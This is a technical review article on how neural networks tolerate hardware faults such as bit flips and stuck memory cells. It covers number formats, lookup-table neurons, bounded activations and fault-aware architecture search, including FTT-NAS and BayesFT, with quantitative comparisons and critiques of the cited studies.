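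The tests covered four small tasks: recognising handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting unusual machine sounds. For each fault rate, the team tried about 100 random patterns of bit flips. Binary networks stayed usable up to a rate of about one in a thousand. At that rate, 32-bit and 16-bit networks lost about 62 percentage points of accuracy on average.

The quantised networks fell in between, and they have a weakness that the formula for a single integer doesn't cover. The weights in each layer share a scale, stored as a floating-point number, and often a zero point, an integer that the computer subtracts from every stored weight so that the range need not be centred on zero. A bit flip in the scale rescales the whole layer's result. A flip in the zero point shifts every weight by the same amount, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

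For a neuron with 100 inputs that all equal 1, the expected squared error from the zero point is 100 times that from all the neuron's weights together, if the zero point and each weight use the same number of bits. Most damaged networks don't have this error, because the scale and zero point that the weights share take up so little memory. In a layer of 200,704 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero point take up 40 of about 1.6 million bits. A designer can store three copies of them with almost no extra memory. Bacellar and colleagues show that when these numbers are protected, the layer behaves like one with plain integer weights.

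### Neurons that look up their answer

A lookup-table neuron takes a few inputs that are each 0 or 1, uses them as a binary address, and outputs the bit stored there, without any multiplication. With three inputs, the table has eight entries, numbered from 0. If these are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the neuron outputs the majority value of its inputs. For example, the inputs 1, 0, 1 form the address 5, where the entry is 1. A table with K inputs has 2^K entries and can represent any yes-or-no function of those inputs.

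The networks that Bacellar and colleagues tested, called differentiable weightless neural networks, consist of layers of such tables. A fixed random pattern determines which bits each table receives. The outputs of one layer form the addresses for the next. Each table in the final layer is assigned to a class, and the network predicts the class whose tables output the most ones. Training usually relies on the slope of the error with respect to each weight, but a table entry has no such slope, so the training method estimates how flipping the entry would change the error.

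If the entry at address 5 flips, the neuron gives a wrong answer for the inputs 1, 0, 1 and the right answer for the other seven combinations. In general, one flip affects one combination in 2^K, so Bacellar and colleagues infer that larger tables are safer. This is true if the number of flips per table is fixed. At a fixed bit-error rate p, however, a larger table has more flips, and the entry used for a given input is wrong with probability p whatever the table's size. Lookup tables still have an advantage at that rate because each output depends on a single stored bit, while the output of a neuron with 100 8-bit weights can depend on 800.

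The vote adds further protection. If each class has the same number of final tables and every table's output is wrong with probability q, wrong zeros and wrong ones affect all classes alike, and the average gap between two classes is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The gap keeps 80% of its size when a tenth of the outputs are wrong and disappears when half are wrong.

The lookup-table networks showed no measurable loss of accuracy at bit-error rates up to one in ten thousand and almost none at one in a thousand. They lost 2% in accuracy with 10% of all bits flipped and 8% with 20% flipped, and they fell to the level of random guessing at 50%. Standard convolutional networks served as the comparison at these high rates. Their floating-point versions had already failed at 1%, the lowest rate in that comparison, and the binary version failed soon after.

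At the same bit-flip rate, a larger network has more flipped bits. The lookup-table network for handwritten digits takes up 6 KiB (about 49,000 bits), while the dense 32-bit network from the precision tests takes up 795 KiB, so a one percent rate means about 490 flips in the former and 65,000 in the latter. Comparing the networks at equal rates is fair for faults that strike every memory cell with the same probability. It does not show how many flips an attacker would need, and that number could be small for the lookup-table network because it has so few bits.

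At the other extreme, a network can partly recover when every stored bit is flipped. In a two-layer network, the first layer then sends the opposite of each correct bit, so the second layer reads the opposite address in an inverted table. It still returns the right answer if the correct address and its opposite originally held different bits, as they often do after training. Networks with two, four and six layers recovered, while those with an odd number of layers tended to give inverted answers. No ordinary fault flips every bit, but the effect confirms that errors in these networks follow simple logical rules.

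The main limitation of lookup tables is their capacity. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown lookup tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The four test tasks are small enough for simple networks to do well on them.

### Bounded activations

Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid limits the error that a neuron can pass on. A step function, which outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, removes the error unless the error changes the input's sign. In the tests, networks with ReLUs failed first and those with step functions last.

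This is compatible with the worst-case theorem, which favours activation functions with a gentle slope, because the two results concern different errors. A gentle slope reduces small errors everywhere. A step blocks even enormous errors as long as they don't change the sign of the total, but it is infinitely steep at zero, so a tiny error can reverse the output when the total is near zero. Steps also reduce the network's capacity, because each neuron passes on only one bit, and training has to use an approximate slope because the function is flat almost everywhere.

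Clipped activations are a compromise that works with already trained networks. Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, noticed that damaged weights produced activations far above the normal range. They replaced each ReLU with a function that leaves values between 0 and a threshold T unchanged and sets all others to zero, so an activation above T becomes zero rather than T.

To choose the threshold T, they first recorded each layer's largest activation on a sample of pictures. They then injected faults and searched below this maximum for the value of T that gave the best accuracy over a range of fault rates. If T is too low, the network loses correct activations, and if it is too high, faulty ones get through. The method doesn't require the original training data or change the weights.

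They tested clipping on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, which was 72.8% accurate without faults. At a bit-error rate of five in ten million, average accuracy over 50 runs was 69.4% with clipping and 51.2% without it. At a tenth of this rate, accuracy in the worst run was 13.7% without clipping but close to 72.8% with it, so the thresholds reduce accuracy very little. For VGG-16, clipping raised accuracy by about 69 percentage points at the higher rate.

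Clipping does not correct errors that stay within the normal range, and it requires a check on every activation for every input. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, bounded the weights instead. After reading each weight from memory, they passed it through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose result always lies between −1 and 1. They also trained the network with this function in place.

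At a bit-error rate of one in 100,000, an ordinary 32-bit floating-point ResNet-18 fell to 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while the version with bounded weights scored 67.3%. Without faults, the bounded version scored 70.3% and the original 69.8%. An 8-bit version that lacked the bounding function and had a wider range than it needed fell to 48.0% at the same error rate. At a rate of one in 10,000, however, the bounded network lost more than half its accuracy.

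### Sparse connections, width and depth

The expected squared error of a neuron's total grows with the number of nonzero inputs. Bacellar and colleagues tested networks with up to 99% of their weights missing, keeping memory size equal so that the sparse networks did not benefit merely from having fewer bits. Networks with at least 90% of their weights missing consistently tolerated more faults than dense ones.

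The formula alone does not explain this result, because with fewer inputs the correct total is usually smaller too, so the relative error may not change. Sparse connections also limit which combinations of inputs a neuron can respond to, and storing the position of each remaining weight uses up part of the memory saved.

Wider networks appeared to be more vulnerable to bit errors. At a bit-error rate p of one in 100,000, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% in accuracy on handwritten digits, while one with 64 stayed robust. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to the systematic part of the error, which grows with the square of the number of inputs, n. But this part is also proportional to p², and for the floating-point weights in the test it is at most p × n times the random part, or about 1% of it for 1,024 inputs.

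A simpler explanation is that the wide network suffers more dangerous flips. It stores about 814,000 numbers and the narrow one about 51,000, so on average eight top exponent bits flip in the wide network and half a bit in the narrow one. In the earlier example of a wide network that tolerated faults better, each weight was smaller in proportion to the width, so losing one neuron did less harm. An exponent flip makes even a small weight enormous, so width helps only if the format keeps the error in proportion to the weight.

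For depth, Bacellar and colleagues use a simple model in which every layer adds a new squared error v and multiplies the squared error it receives by g. After L layers, the squared error is

v·(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)).

If g is 0.5, this never exceeds 2v, however many layers there are. If g is 1, it grows in proportion to the depth. If g is 2, six layers give 63v. In tests of networks with one to six layers, the deeper networks were less tolerant. Part of the decline may again be because deeper networks store more bits. Removing layers reduces what the network can compute with a given number of neurons, so a shallow network may need to be very wide to do a task that a deep one does well.

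### Numbers outside the bound

All these calculations assume that the designer has bounded every number that a fault can reach, but in most quantised networks the biases are an exception. Each neuron, or each group of neurons that share weights, has a bias, a constant added to its total. The products of 8-bit weights and activations add up to totals too large for 8 bits, so the computer keeps each total as a 32-bit integer. It stores the bias in the same form so that it can add it directly, without rounding. Biases are so few that the extra bits take up little storage.

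The format of a stored number greatly affects how much damage a fault can do. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by 128 steps, while flipping the top bit of a 32-bit integer changes it by more than two billion, though biases, which are stored as 32-bit integers, use smaller steps. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in six quantised convolutional networks. They flipped one random bit at a time in each array of stored numbers and averaged the squared change in the output scores over 200 trials. This average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median array of 32-bit biases as for the median array of 8-bit weights.

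A random flip seldom hits a bias, but biases can still cause most of the expected error. If they make up 1% of the bits, and flipping one of those bits causes 1,000 times the squared change that flipping a weight bit does, they account for about 91% of the total. The formula for 8-bit weights would then cover only the remaining 9%.

A lookup-table network can have the same gap. Its table entries are single bits, so flipping one cannot cause a large error, but the fault tests did not include the wiring between the tables. If a device stores this wiring in memory that can also develop faults, a flip there can connect a table to the wrong input, so the measured tolerance does not cover the whole network.

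## Searching for a fault-tolerant architecture

A designer can compare number formats and neuron types one at a time, but a network's layout (its operations and the connections between them) allows far too many combinations for that. Architecture search automates the comparison. A program generates a structure, scores it, and uses the score to generate better ones.

Searches that score each structure by injecting faults began with FTT-NAS, published by Ning and colleagues in 2020. Schorn, Elsken and colleagues had already searched for networks that tolerate bit flips in their activations, in *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks* (2019), although Ning and colleagues believed they were the first to make networks more fault-tolerant by optimising the architecture. Schorn and colleagues' method measured a candidate's accuracy after training but estimated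 its fault tolerance from the layout alone, mainly by penalising layers with few neurons. They injected faults only to check the finished networks.

### The candidates

FTT-NAS designs convolutional networks for images. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Its output has several channels, each a map of where one pattern occurs. An ordinary 3×3 convolution computes each output value from a square of nine neighbouring positions in every input channel.

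Every candidate network is a chain of cells. Normal cells keep the image's resolution and reduction cells halve it. All normal cells share one layout and all reduction cells share another, so the search has to design only two cells.

A cell has six nodes. The first two hold the outputs of the two previous cells. Each of the other four takes two inputs from earlier nodes, applies an operation to each, and adds the results. There are 11 possible operations:

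- no connection, or a skip connection that passes the input on unchanged
- the average or the maximum of a 3×3 square
- a 1×1 convolution, which combines the channels at a single position
- an ordinary convolution, 3×3 or 5×5
- a separable convolution, 3×3 or 5×5, which first filters each channel by itself and then combines the channels with 1×1 convolutions
- a dilated convolution, 3×3 or 5×5, which leaves gaps between the positions it reads and so covers a wider area.

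The third node can choose each input from two earlier nodes, the fourth from three, the fifth from four and the sixth from five. Each node makes this choice twice and also chooses two operations, so the number of possible cells is

(2 × 3 × 4 × 5)² × 11^8 ≈ 3.1 × 10^12.

With two cells to design, there are about 9.5 × 10^24 candidates. Swapping a node's two inputs leaves the network unchanged, and removing these duplicates leaves about 5 × 10^22.

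### Scoring candidates with a super-network

The obvious way to score a candidate is to train it and measure its accuracy, but an early architecture search that did this needed thousands of full training runs, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). FTT-NAS instead uses a super-network, one large network that contains every possible connection and operation, each with its own weights. It scores a candidate by running only the parts of the super-network that the candidate uses. Two candidates that both have a 3×3 convolution between the same nodes use the same weights for it.

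The score is only an estimate. The shared weights have to work in many candidates, so they are not the weights any one candidate would learn if trained alone.

A second, much smaller network, the controller, generates the candidates. It picks two inputs and two operations for each of the four free nodes in each of the two cells, making 32 choices in total. It assigns a probability to every option and picks at random according to these probabilities. At first the picks are close to arbitrary, but the search gradually shifts the probabilities towards choices that score well.

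The controller's reward for a candidate is

R = (1 − α) × clean accuracy + α × accuracy under faults,

where the program measures the second accuracy after injecting random faults. The weight α determines how much clean accuracy the designer would give up for fault tolerance. Suppose one candidate is 90% accurate without faults and 60% with them, and another is 85% and 75% accurate. With α = 0.2, the first wins by 84 to 83. With α = 0.5, the second wins by 80 to 75. Ning and colleagues used 0.2 for faults in weights and 0.5 for faults in the neurons' totals.

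### Training the weights and the controller in turn

Training alternates between the shared weights and the controller. Ning and colleagues trained the weights on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and the controller on the other 20%. The controller's rewards therefore come from images the weights were not trained on, which prevents it from favouring candidates that have just memorised their examples.

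In the first phase, the controller picks a candidate for each batch of pictures, and the program injects a random pattern of faults. It measures the candidate's error with and without the faults, then adjusts the candidate's weights to reduce a weighted average of the two errors. The weighting works like the one in the reward. For weight faults, the error under faults counted for 70%.

In the second phase, the shared weights stay fixed. The controller picks a candidate, and the program calculates its reward on one batch and compares it with a running average of earlier rewards. If the average is 0.70 and the candidate scores 0.74, the controller's parameters shift to make the choices behind this candidate more likely. A score below the average makes them less likely. An additional term rewards the controller for varying its choices, which helps keep it from settling on one design too early.

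The two phases alternate for 100 rounds. The controller's share of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 pictures, so even with one picture per batch it could try at most a million candidates. That is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the search relies on the controller learning which choices tend to work. At the end, the controller picks a final architecture, which goes through 100 rounds of fault-tolerant training on its own.

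### Results with stuck cells

The main experiment on weights tested stuck-at faults in resistive memory, with one cell per weight. The faults hit 8% of the weights at random, setting 6.7% to zero and 1.3% to the largest magnitude the 8-bit format allows, with their sign unchanged. Ning and colleagues write that this ratio follows measurements on a real device, but in their own description of that device the ratio is reversed, with most stuck cells at the largest magnitude. If the description is correct, the faults in the experiment were much milder than those in the device, because most weights are small and a jump to the maximum changes them far more than a drop to zero.

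The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8% of the weights stuck. W-FTT-Net is the network the search found. W-FT-Net comes from a search that injected faults when calculating the reward but not when training the shared weights. Operations are the calculations needed to process one image.

| Network | Trained without faults | Trained with faults | Weights | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 17.8% | 60.8% | 11.16 million | 1,110 million |
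| VGG-16 | 14.3% | 58.5% | 14.65 million | 626 million |
| MobileNet-V2 | 11.7% | 35.7% | 2.30 million | 182 million |
| W-FT-Net | 19.6% | – | 3.05 million | 1,020 million |
| W-FTT-Net | – | 69.6% | 2.71 million | 919 million |
| W-FTT-Net, twice as wide | – | 79.3% | 10.78 million | 3,655 million |

W-FTT-Net was 8.8 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-18, with a quarter of the weights and 17% fewer operations. Its advantage depends on the fault rate. With 4% of the weights stuck, the two networks were practically equal, at 86.2% and 86.4%. Without faults, ResNet-18 was slightly more accurate, at 92.0% against 90.8%. With 12% stuck, W-FTT-Net was more accurate, at 38.4% against 25.6%.

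Doubling the number of channels raised accuracy at 8% faults by another 9.7 points. It also quadrupled the weights and operations, because the size of a convolution is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. The wider network has about as many weights as ResNet-18 and is 18.5 points more accurate, but it needs 3.3 times as many operations. The gain from widening agrees with the earlier calculation that, at a fixed fault rate, large errors are rarer in a wider layer.

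Because stuck cells differ from bit flips, Ning and colleagues ran two further tests on W-FTT-Net, which had been trained with whole weights stuck. In one, each bit of a weight had its own cell, and a fault fixed that bit at 0 or 1. In the other, random bits of ordinary 8-bit weights flipped. W-FTT-Net outperformed the three standard networks at every tested rate, but Ning and colleagues published the results only as curves, so its exact lead under bit flips is unknown. Liu and colleagues repeat these curves in their survey, but Ning co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

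The fault model places faults in the convolution weights but not in the biases, where they do more damage in many quantised networks.

### What the search itself contributes

Most of the improvement came from fault-tolerant training. It raised ResNet-18 from 17.8% to 60.8% without changing its structure, and VGG-16 by a similar amount.

The search helped little when the networks trained without faults. W-FT-Net scored 19.6%, less than two points above an ordinary ResNet-18, and it did worse than ResNet-18 at lower fault rates. With 4% of the weights stuck, it scored 54.2% and ResNet-18 scored 64.8%. Ning and colleagues conclude that architecture search should be combined with fault-tolerant training. However, their comparison doesn't show at which stage that training matters, because W-FT-Net never had a final training with faults, which might have brought it close to W-FTT-Net.

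A better test of the search is to compare its result with randomly chosen architectures. Ning and colleagues drew five at random from the same set of candidates and trained them with the same faults. Their accuracies were 36.7%, 45.6%, 60.3%, 63.6% and 64.0%. W-FTT-Net scored 68.5% in this comparison, about a point less than in the main experiment, so a one-point difference between networks is little evidence that one is better.

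With at most 2.6 million weights each, two of the five random networks beat ResNet-18 and a third almost matched it. Part of W-FTT-Net's lead over ResNet-18 therefore comes from how people designed the cells and the list of operations. The search improved on the best random network by 4.5 points and on the average one by 14.5.

The comparison covers only six networks, so a search no better than a random draw would still have had a one in six chance of producing the best one. W-FTT-Net was also the largest of the six, and accuracy rose almost in step with the number of operations. But size probably explains little of the 4.5-point difference, because W-FTT-Net needs only 5% more operations than the best random network, and making it four times as large gained less than ten points. Most likely, the search gains a few points over a handful of random attempts, while fault-tolerant training gains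 about 40.

### Why the best operations depend on the fault

Ning and colleagues ran a second search for an architecture that tolerates faults in the calculation. They considered FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures by writing bits into memory. If a bit that configures an adder flips, the adder can produce a sum that is too large or too small by a power of two. Each value in the network results from many additions, so the probability that it is wrong is roughly the error rate per operation times the number of operations used to compute it.

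This favours operations that need less arithmetic. With 64 input channels, an ordinary 3×3 convolution needs 9 × 64 = 576 multiplications and additions for each value. If one calculation in 10,000 goes wrong, about 5.8% of the values are wrong. The first stage of a separable convolution needs 9 calculations per value and a 1×1 stage needs 64, so the error rates for their values are 0.09% and 0.64%. The controller chose mostly separable and dilated convolutions, as Ning and colleagues had expected.

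For stuck weights, the search selected mostly ordinary convolutions. Each weight has the same 8% chance of being stuck, so an operation with fewer weights has the same share of wrong ones on average. A separable convolution's smaller size therefore doesn't protect it from stuck weights as it does from calculation errors.

Ning and colleagues suggest that ordinary convolutions tolerate faults better because their weights are smaller. In a test network, the average weight magnitude was 0.036 for 3×3 convolutions, 0.112 for 1×1 convolutions and 0.140 for the channel-by-channel filters of separable convolutions. When weights span a narrower range, a weight stuck at the largest magnitude is closer to its correct value. But the same absolute error does more relative harm when the correct weights are small. The test confirms the difference in size but not that it causes the difference in tolerance.

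The number of weights per filter may matter too. A channel-by-channel 3×3 filter has only nine weights. If 1.3% of all weights are stuck at the largest magnitude, about 11% of these filters contain at least one stuck weight, which can dominate the other eight at every position in the image. An ordinary filter with 576 weights contains seven or eight stuck weights on average, but their errors can partly cancel.

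The standard networks show the same reversal. After fault-tolerant training, MobileNet-V2, which consists largely of separable convolutions, was the worst of the three under stuck weights. It was the best under calculation errors at a rate of one in 10,000, with 68.1% against 60.6% for ResNet-18 and 11.1% for VGG-16. Before fault-tolerant training, it had been the most vulnerable to calculation errors as well, so a ranking can change with the training method even if the fault model stays the same.

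F-FTT-Net, the network that the second search found, reached 86.2% at that rate with only 0.65 million weights. At three times the rate, it scored 51.0%, slightly more than MobileNet-V2's 47.8%. Five random architectures scored far less, between 10.8% and 32.2%. The search therefore helped more here than under stuck weights, mainly because most random architectures learned almost nothing when trained with so many errors.

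Using only the most frequent operation in F-FTT-Net, the 5×5 separable convolution, was not enough to match its accuracy under faults. Five stacked layers of these convolutions reached 65.1% at a fault rate of one in 10,000. Ning and colleagues then built six networks that used only this operation but had more varied connections, one of them with the connections of F-FTT-Net. The best of the six reached 77.5%, compared with 86.2% for F-FTT-Net, which uses a mixture of operations.

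The effect of width also depends on the type of fault. More channels helped against stuck weights. When the faults are calculation errors, more channels still add capacity, but they also require more additions for each value, so the best width falls as the error rate rises.

A search result is therefore reliable only for the fault model used in the search, or for one that damages the same numbers in a similar way. For example, W-FTT-Net also leads under random bit flips, which also hit weights and keep them within the 8-bit range. Ning and colleagues never combined faults in weights with faults in calculations, and they warn that even another FPGA design, in which successive calculations reuse the same adders, could favour different architectures.

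### Later evidence

Weights in resistive memory can also drift from their stored values. *BayesFT* (Ye, Mei and colleagues, 2022) modelled this drift by multiplying every weight by a random factor. In their tests, networks with more layers tolerated less drift. Ye and colleagues also warn that ordinary architecture searches can mislead, because most choose among large models built for accuracy. Their result on depth is compatible with the benefit of width in FTT-NAS, because they added layers rather than channels.

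Normalisation also made drift more harmful. A normalisation layer adjusts its inputs to a standard average and spread, then multiplies and shifts them by learned numbers. An error in one of these numbers affects many values at once. In FTT-NAS, both ordinary convolutions include normalisation, so the search could not choose them without it. Ye and colleagues kept the network's layout fixed and searched only for the best dropout rate in each layer.

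*AnalogNAS-Bench* (Bessalah, Abdelmoumen and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of how architecture affects tolerance. It uses a set of 15,625 architectures, few enough to train every one on CIFAR-10, and simulates the noise of analog memory, which stores weights as electrical conductances. This noise shifts many weights slightly, whereas a stuck cell shifts a few weights a lot, so the results are only indirect evidence about stuck cells.

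Accuracy without noise was a poor predictor of accuracy with noise. When two architectures were compared, the one that was more accurate without noise was also more accurate with it only about two-thirds of the time. Training with simulated noise raised the median accuracy from 60.7% to 85.5%, so training was again the larger factor. But architectures that had scored below 20% under noise still averaged only 65.7% after this training.

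Small convolutions were again fragile. Among architectures that were accurate without noise, 1×1 convolutions made up 9.5% of the operations in the robust ones and 26.1% in the others. Bessalah and colleagues attribute this to the small part of the memory array that a 1×1 convolution uses, whereas FTT-NAS attributes it to the size of the weights. The cause is therefore less well established than the pattern. The order of operations also mattered, since two architectures with the same operations in a different order scored 86.0% and 44.3% under noise.

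Bessalah and colleagues could also compare search methods with the true optimum. After a simulated day of drift, the best of all the architectures was 90.5% accurate, and the one found by a random search guided by a model that predicted accuracy was 89.9%. A better search could have gained at most 0.6 points on this measure. It could still have found a more stable network, because the accuracy of the random search's network varied by 3.7 points over a month, compared with 0.8 for the best one. Nobody can measure how far a search falls short of the optimum in a set as large as that of FTT-NAS.

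Few researchers have continued this line of work. The survey *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) lists six searches for networks that withstand deliberately altered images but only three for networks that withstand hardware noise, all of them for in-memory computing. Their accuracies cannot be ranked against W-FTT-Net's 69.6% because each used a different kind of noise. Gambella and colleagues also find that robustness generally rises with model size, but their main example concerns altered images, where a network with 3.3 times as many weights as ResNet-18 gained about 5%.

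The largest gap in FTT-NAS is in the list of operations. Every candidate used 8-bit numbers, and none could replace the ReLU with a bounded activation function. The search therefore could not select the options that Bacellar and colleagues later found to matter under bit flips, such as low precision and bounded activations.

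## Why the search is expensive and how it has been made cheaper

Adding number formats and activation functions to the list of options would make the search larger. Three formats and three activation functions, for example, give nine versions of every layout. The designer has to train each version that the search tries and then test it under faults, so the total cost is roughly

candidates × (training + fault patterns × fault rates × test inputs).

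The unit of computation here is one run of the network on one input. A training step takes about three units per picture, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as the run itself. The table gives an example for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures.

| Step for one candidate | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training for 100 rounds | 100 × 50,000 × 3 | 15 million |
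| Test without faults | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Test with 200 fault patterns at each of five fault rates | 200 × 5 × 10,000 | 10 million |

An ordinary architecture search trains each candidate network and tests it without faults. A search for fault-tolerant architectures also tests each network with faults, which takes a thousand times as much computation as the test without them. Fault-tolerant training can also double the computation needed for training, because the program has to run each batch both with and without faults.

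A super-network saves most of the training, since all candidates share one set of weights, but it doesn't reduce the fault testing. A thousand candidates would still need 10 billion runs. Ning and colleagues avoided this by scoring each candidate on one batch of pictures with one fault pattern. Each score is noisy, but the controller learns from many of them, so much of the noise averages out.

Early searches that trained every candidate separately took a lot of computing time, even when they ignored faults. Schorn and colleagues put the search that produced NASNet-A, an image network, at 2,000 GPU-days (48,000 GPU-hours). They estimate that their own search, which accounts for fault tolerance, needed about a hundredth of that, or about 480 GPU-hours. Ye and colleagues name the GPUs they used for BayesFT but do not report the computing time.

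### Rare failures need many tests

Suppose that a random fault pattern ruins a network with probability q. The chance that n patterns all miss the failure is (1 − q)^n, or approximately e^(−qn). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n ≈ ln(20)/q ≈ 3/q.

A collapse that happens once in a thousand fault patterns takes about 3,000 patterns to find. With five fault rates and the full set of test pictures, that comes to 150 million runs per candidate, which takes ten times as much computation as training it. A designer looking only for collapses can use a hundred pictures, which are enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 10%, and this reduces the total to 1.5 million runs.

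Published tests use far fewer patterns. Bacellar and colleagues used about 100 for each measurement, which gives a 10% chance of seeing a collapse that one pattern in a thousand causes. Even so, they judged that repeating all their comparisons on larger convolutional networks would take too much computation. Schorn and colleagues used 200 patterns, which raises the chance to 18%. If none of the 200 causes a collapse, the tester can only rule out collapse rates above about 1.5%, again with 95% confidence. To measure the collapse rate q to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 failures, which takes about 100,000 patterns if q is one in a thousand.

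Average accuracy can hide such a collapse. A network that is 90% accurate under 999 fault patterns and 10% accurate under the thousandth averages 89.92%. A second network that drops from 90% to 89.8% under every pattern has a lower average, so a search that maximises the average would choose the first, even though the second is clearly better for a self-driving car.

Tyagi, Gan and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure in ten networks in *Thales* (2023). The average accuracy after a fault had a correlation of −0.90 with how often a fault reduced accuracy by more than 20%. For drops of more than 40%, the correlation was only −0.53, which could easily be chance with ten networks. The average is therefore least informative about the worst failures. Measurements in a later section show that language models also have rare collapses.

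### A score calculated from the layout

Schorn and colleagues replaced the fault tests during the search with a formula. It starts from relevance, a measure of how much each neuron contributes to the output. The correct class receives a relevance of 1, which a standard procedure distributes backwards through the network so that the neurons of every layer share a total of 1. In a layer with n outputs, the average relevance is therefore 1/n, and an error in one output matters more if n is small. The formula adds this up over all layers:

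sensitivity = Σ k × a / n.

The factor k is 4 if the next layer uses max-pooling, which here keeps only the largest of every four values, and 1 otherwise. Harmful faults mostly turn a small value into a large one, so max-pooling tends to keep the faulty values. The factor a is 2 if the network adds the layer's output to another layer's output, because the sum is wrong wherever either output is wrong. Otherwise it is 1.

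Three plain layers with 8,000, 4,000 and 500 outputs have a sensitivity of 1/8,000 + 1/4,000 + 1/500 = 0.002375, and the smallest layer accounts for 84% of it. The calculation requires neither training nor test pictures.

The search began with 15 simple networks and altered them at random over 300 rounds, for example by inserting a layer, multiplying the number of filters or removing a connection. Each altered network inherited its parent's weights, so it needed only some further training. In each round, the program calculated the sensitivity, number of operations and two measures of memory traffic of every new network. It then trained only some of them, favouring those unlike the networks it already had. It discarded a network if another was at least as good on every measure and better on one.

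Schorn and colleagues then trained the 50 most accurate networks from scratch and injected bit flips into their 8-bit activations. At a bit-error rate of 0.3%, the correlation between the sensitivity and the share of pictures whose classification changed was 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of German traffic signs. The formula therefore accounts for about 55% and 81% of the variation in that share between networks.

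The sensitivity formula was less reliable at low fault rates. On the traffic signs, the network with the highest validation accuracy had twice the sensitivity of the least sensitive network, yet it withstood faults at these rates much better. Schorn and colleagues suggest that good accuracy adds tolerance that the formula leaves out. This weakness matters in practice because most hardware operates at low fault rates.

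They report up to seven times better tolerance than MobileNetV2 and NASNet-A, but for a network they enlarged after the search. At a bit-error rate of 0.5%, faults changed at least 75% of MobileNetV2's classifications and at least 65% of NASNet-A's. The best network from the search stayed below 20%, which is at least three times better. Giving it eight times as many filters in every layer lowered the figure to 11.3% but greatly increased memory traffic. Depth may explain part of the difference, since none of the networks from the search had more than six convolutional layers, while the largest version of NASNet-A had 170.

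All these faults were in activations, and there is good reason to doubt that the formula works for faults in weights. A first layer with 16 filters of size 3×3 turns a colour picture of 32×32 pixels into 16,384 outputs, so it counts as very safe under the formula. But the layer has only 432 weights, and an error in any one of them affects about a thousand outputs. The formula also leaves out the number format, although in most of the networks faults did more harm when the 8-bit range covered the most extreme values than when it cut them off.

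### Fewer settings to search

BayesFT instead reduces the number of options by searching only over dropout rates, one for each layer except the last. An eight-layer network therefore requires a search over only seven rates.

Ye and colleagues chose the rates by Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems in which each trial takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, assuming that similar settings give similar scores. The model predicts a score for every untried setting, along with the uncertainty of that prediction, and the program uses both to pick the next trial.

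The program alternates between training the weights with the current dropout rates and choosing new rates, so it doesn't have to train a new network for each trial. It scores the rates by averaging the network's error over several random drift patterns. Scores become outdated as the weights change, and the published algorithm rescores all earlier rates with the latest weights. Fifty trials would then need about 1,200 evaluations, each with several drift patterns. Ye and colleagues don't state how many patterns they used.

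The drift model in BayesFT multiplies each weight by e^λ, where λ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.6, about two-thirds of the weights end up between 0.55 and 1.82 times their correct value. At this level, an ordinary network that recognises traffic signs fell to about 10% accuracy, while the BayesFT version stayed at about 70%. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, BayesFT lost less than 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The paper gives the improvement as up to 10 times in one place and more than 10 to 100 times in another, without defining the measure.

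These results do not show how much the search contributed. Ye and colleagues compared BayesFT with ordinary training and three other protection methods, but not with the same network using one hand-picked dropout rate throughout. That comparison matters because their preliminary tests had already found that dropout improves tolerance. They also do not report how well the statistical model predicted the scores of untried rates. Because dropout normally stops once training ends, BayesFT adjusts how a given structure learns and cannot find a better structure.

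The method would work with other fault models, since the designer only has to change how the program samples faults. The dropout rates it found for drift may not suit bit flips, because a flipped bit can change a weight's sign or make a zero weight nonzero, which drift never does.

### Testing the most important faults

Tyagi and colleagues kept fault injection but reduced the number of faults to test. They studied single bit flips in flip-flops, the processor circuits that each hold one bit between steps of a calculation, and assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory. Their measure is the average accuracy after one such fault, with each possible fault weighted by its probability.

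Testing every fault is impractical. MobileNet has about 3.5 billion possible faults, and testing them at one second each would take 111 years. A detailed simulation of the circuit is even slower. Tyagi and colleagues tested all 2.6 billion faults for a single small layer, which took 216,000 processor-hours.

Picking faults uniformly at random is wasteful because some are far more likely to occur than others. The longer a value stays in a flip-flop, the more likely a fault is to corrupt it. In YOLOv3, a network that locates objects in pictures, a weight in the first convolutional layer is about 60 times as likely to have a fault as one in the twelfth.

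Uniform sampling can misestimate accuracy badly when a few faults are much more likely than the rest. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible faults together have a 90% chance of being the one that occurs, and that accuracy is 90% after any fault. Uniform sampling picks one of those ten only 1% of the time, so each such pick must count 90 times in the average. If 100 samples include two of them, the estimated accuracy is 171%. If they include none, it is 9%. Tyagi and colleagues found that, even after thousands of samples, uniform sampling gave accuracy estimates above 100% for the three larger networks they tested.

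Importance sampling picks likely faults more often and corrects for this when averaging the results. If the program picks each fault with its real probability, every sample counts equally and the example gives 90% at once. Tyagi and colleagues also picked faults in the exponent bits of floating-point numbers more often, since these faults usually do more harm. A poor guess about which bits matter makes the estimate converge more slowly but doesn't bias it.

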